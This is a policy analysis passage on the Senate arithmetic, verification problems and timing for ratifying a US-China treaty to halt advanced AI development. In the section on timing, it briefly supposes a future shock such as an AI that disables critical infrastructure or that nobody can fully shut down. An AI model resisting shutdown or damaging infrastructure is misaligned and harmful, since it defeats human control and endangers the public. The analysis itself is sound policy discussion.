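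Some of the new Democrats would have reason to hesitate. Eight of the nine seats the party gained are in states that Trump won in 2024, and 18 of the 56 Democrats will represent such states. WPXI's *The Latest*, an Associated Press report, described many of the incoming senators as moderates from Republican-leaning states. At most 17 of the 56 signed the September letter asking Trump to negotiate with China and consider a mutual pause. The others have not said they would oppose a treaty, but some Democrats, including Chris Coons, have argued for the past two years that the United States must win the AI race.

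Chris Van Hollen, who led the letter, ran for Democratic leader and lost to Chuck Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. According to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026), Van Hollen's supporters wanted a more populist economic agenda and tougher opposition to Trump, so the result is poor evidence of how Democrats feel about AI. But it means that Schumer, who has pressed for tighter limits on China's access to chips, will decide when the Senate votes on a treaty.

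A doubtful Democrat could help a treaty by staying away. If three Democrats vote no, the treaty needs 14 Republicans. If the same three are absent, 97 senators vote, the treaty needs 65 votes, and 12 Republicans are enough. The gap grows with the number of doubters:

- With five Democrats voting no, it needs 16 Republicans, but with five absent it needs 13.
- With ten voting no, it needs 21 Republicans, but with ten absent it needs 14.

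A president who could not persuade the last few Democrats would do well to ask them to miss the vote or to answer "present", as Robert Byrd did on the test ban. Two or three senators might do this without attracting attention, but ten probably could not.

### Overriding a veto and approving a treaty

After the midterms, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thought that 60 Senate votes for an AI bill, enough to overcome a filibuster, were "probably possible" in the new Congress. He did not think Congress yet had a supermajority for the rules he considers the minimum for safety, ones strong enough to slow development while AI is near the human level.

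Wiblin was talking about overriding Trump's veto, whereas a treaty would reach the Senate only if the president had signed it and wanted it approved. Republicans who would not defy Trump over an AI law might follow him on a treaty, so Wiblin's assessment does not show that a treaty backed by Trump would fail. It is more worrying for a Democratic president's treaty, because Republicans would again have to decide whether to support strict rules without their party leader's backing. Senators would also have to accept stricter limits under a halt than under the slowdown Wiblin had in mind.

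He named Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn as Republican leaders on AI, but Blackburn will leave the Senate in January. He also cited polling in which about four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. However, the question did not mention China or a halt, and similar majorities did little to help the test ban.

Wiblin expects some narrower measures to win 70, 80 or even 90 votes. He thinks Congress would probably support tighter export controls and stronger enforcement against chip smuggling, and that these would improve America's position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. He would also require companies to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, which he thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing. Passing such laws first would only partly resemble the path to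 Kigali, because the 2020 refrigerant law made nearly the same cuts as the treaty, while chip controls would weaken China without limiting American AI development.

### A treaty from Trump or from his successor

Trump could submit a treaty at any time until his term ends on 20 January 2029. His signature would probably win more Republican votes than any concession a Democrat could offer. Reagan won 42 of 46 Republicans for the INF Treaty. The same share of 44 Republicans would be 40, and Trump would need only 11. His support would also protect the 18 Democrats from states he won, since few of their opponents would attack them for voting with him.

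Trump could still lose some Republicans, as George W. Bush did over the Law of the Sea Convention. John Thune, who remains the Republican leader, voted against the Kigali Amendment. But if all 56 Democrats supported a Trump treaty, blocking it would take 34 of the 44 Republicans, and many of them would be relying on his voters for re-election in 2028.

The greater obstacle is that Trump has rejected international control of AI and has not begun negotiating a halt. He would also have to move quickly, because a treaty still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2029 would go back to committee. The Senate approved INF less than six months after its signing, New START after about eight months and START I after 14. At those speeds, Trump and Xi would have to sign by about July 2028, April 2028 or October 2027, respectively, for the Senate to vote by the end of December 2028. On each of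 those schedules, the 2028 presidential election would fall between the signing and the vote. The Senate approved START I a month before a presidential election, but 93 senators supported that treaty.

A Democratic president could not submit a treaty until late January 2029, and would face a different Senate. Thirty-five seats are up in November 2028, 19 Republican and 16 Democratic. Five of the Democratic seats are in states that Trump won in 2024 (Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, Ohio and Pennsylvania), while Republicans are defending none in states he lost. Democrats would need eight of 41 Republicans to reach 67 votes if they held 59 seats, and 17 of 50 if they held 50.

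The New START share would produce 67 votes if Democrats held at least 52 seats. The test ban share would require 64, a gain of eight. These rows are the most relevant for a Democratic president, because New START and the test ban are the two arms treaties since the 1960s that a Democratic president negotiated and brought to a vote. Two votes are too few to show which result is more likely to recur. A Republican might also win the presidency in 2028, and if he wanted a halt, he would have Trump's advantage with Republican senators.

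The other difference concerns who will chair the Foreign Relations Committee. The National reported after the election that Coons was widely expected to get the post, but no announcement had been made by the end of November, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). If he gets it, he would probably still be chairman in 2029 as long as Democrats kept the Senate.

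With a Democratic vice president to break ties, Republicans would need a net gain of seven seats to take the majority under a Democratic president. If they held all their own seats, they would have to win the five Democratic seats in Trump states and two more elsewhere. If Republicans won the majority, Jim Risch of Idaho, the current chairman, might return to the post. Joel Rubin, a State Department official under Obama, called him a "longstanding hawk" in JNS's *If Dems take Senate, expect 'uptick' in oversight on all things Israel*. Jesse Helms showed under Clinton how long a hostile chairman can hold up a Democratic president's treaty.

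Trump would therefore find it easier to reach 67 votes, but he shows little sign of wanting a treaty. A Democratic successor might be keener on one but would probably have to win over more Republican sceptics. Supporters who wait until 2029 would also be betting that AI companies do not reach superintelligence before then. Wiblin pointed to growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027.

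### Verification

Doubts about verification hurt SALT II and both test ban treaties. They would probably hurt a halt treaty more, because nobody can yet tell senators how much undetected cheating would matter. A secret nuclear test would have left the American arsenal intact, whereas a secret superintelligence might give its owner an advantage the United States could not overcome.

Stolen models would make this harder. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a lower ceiling for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, because a developer who starts with a capable model has less left to do. If China had copied the best American models, a small hidden site would be more dangerous. Laws that protect model weights would reduce that risk, but only for models not yet stolen.

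Supporters would have a stronger case on verification than the test ban's sponsors had, because large training runs should be easier to detect than the smallest nuclear tests. The runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity. Sponsors might also win votes by narrowing or leaving out the ban on certain kinds of research, which inspectors could hardly enforce. But developers would then have more freedom to find ways of building powerful AI within the computing limit, which would make the treaty less effective.

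### International authority

The two-country council in the draft halt treaty would answer part of the sovereignty objection that hurt the Law of the Sea and disabilities conventions. The inspections would be far more intrusive than anything the Seabed Authority does, but senators accepted Russian inspections of nuclear bases under New START. Search-warrant conditions like those the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 could probably satisfy some Republicans, as long as China received the same protection.

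Senators might object more to the new powers a halt would give their own government. Capito explained in 2022 that she could support Kigali because Congress had already passed the law to carry it out, so approval would give the Environmental Protection Agency no new authority. A halt treaty, by contrast, would require Congress to give some agency the power to stop private research and monitor private computers, which would alarm senators such as Rand Paul, who objected to Kennedy's much smaller bill. This objection would be stronger for a halt than for any treaty in the table.

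### Distrust of China

A confrontation over Taiwan could hurt a treaty with China, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan hurt SALT II. Distrust of China is already common in both parties. Even in the Kigali debate, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for Dan Sullivan's amendment against treating China as a developing country.

All 27 Republicans who voted against Kigali, including Sullivan, had first voted for Sullivan's amendment. A tough position on China is easy to support, but it does not necessarily win votes for the agreement it is attached to. The amendment may have helped persuade some of the 21 Republicans who voted yes, but the roll call cannot show that.

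Distrust could also help a halt treaty in a way that it could not help SALT II. Moscow already had its missiles, and rejecting the treaty left it free to keep them. China does not yet have superintelligence, so a senator who fears what Beijing would do with it has a reason to want a verified agreement that stops both countries. But a senator who doubts that inspectors would catch China cheating is likely to conclude that the United States should stay ahead instead. Distrust of China would therefore probably lose a halt treaty more votes than it gained, unless inspections were much more convincing than those in the current drafts.

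### Timing

SALT II was delayed too long, while the test ban reached the Senate floor too early. Senator John Warner of Virginia opposed the test ban as written but tried to avoid a vote because of the message that outright rejection would send to other countries, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999).

A Senate rejection would do more damage to a halt treaty than it did to the test ban. At the time of that vote, only 26 of the 44 countries that had to ratify the test ban had done so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. American approval would not have brought it into force, and governments kept observing their testing moratoriums after the Senate rejected it. A two-country halt would depend directly on the Senate's vote. If senators rejected it, China would have little reason to keep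 to its side, and companies in both countries would have reason to speed up AI development.

Delay would also do more harm than it did with SALT II or the Law of the Sea Convention, because AI companies would keep building more capable systems while a halt treaty was pending.

Outside events might help a halt treaty more than they helped SALT II. Wiblin thinks the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. He guesses that a supermajority would require another shock at least as large, such as an AI that disabled critical infrastructure or that nobody could fully shut down. He thinks a severe shock could make willingness to act 10 or 100 times greater. This is a guess, and a shock could also hurt the treaty's chances, because many senators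 would want to race harder if people blamed China for it.

Wiblin advises people to draft good legislation now, so that it is ready when the mood changes. A treaty would need more preparation than a bill, because China would also have to agree to the text. Unless American and Chinese negotiators had already settled most of it, including how inspections would work, senators might lose interest before there was a treaty to vote on.
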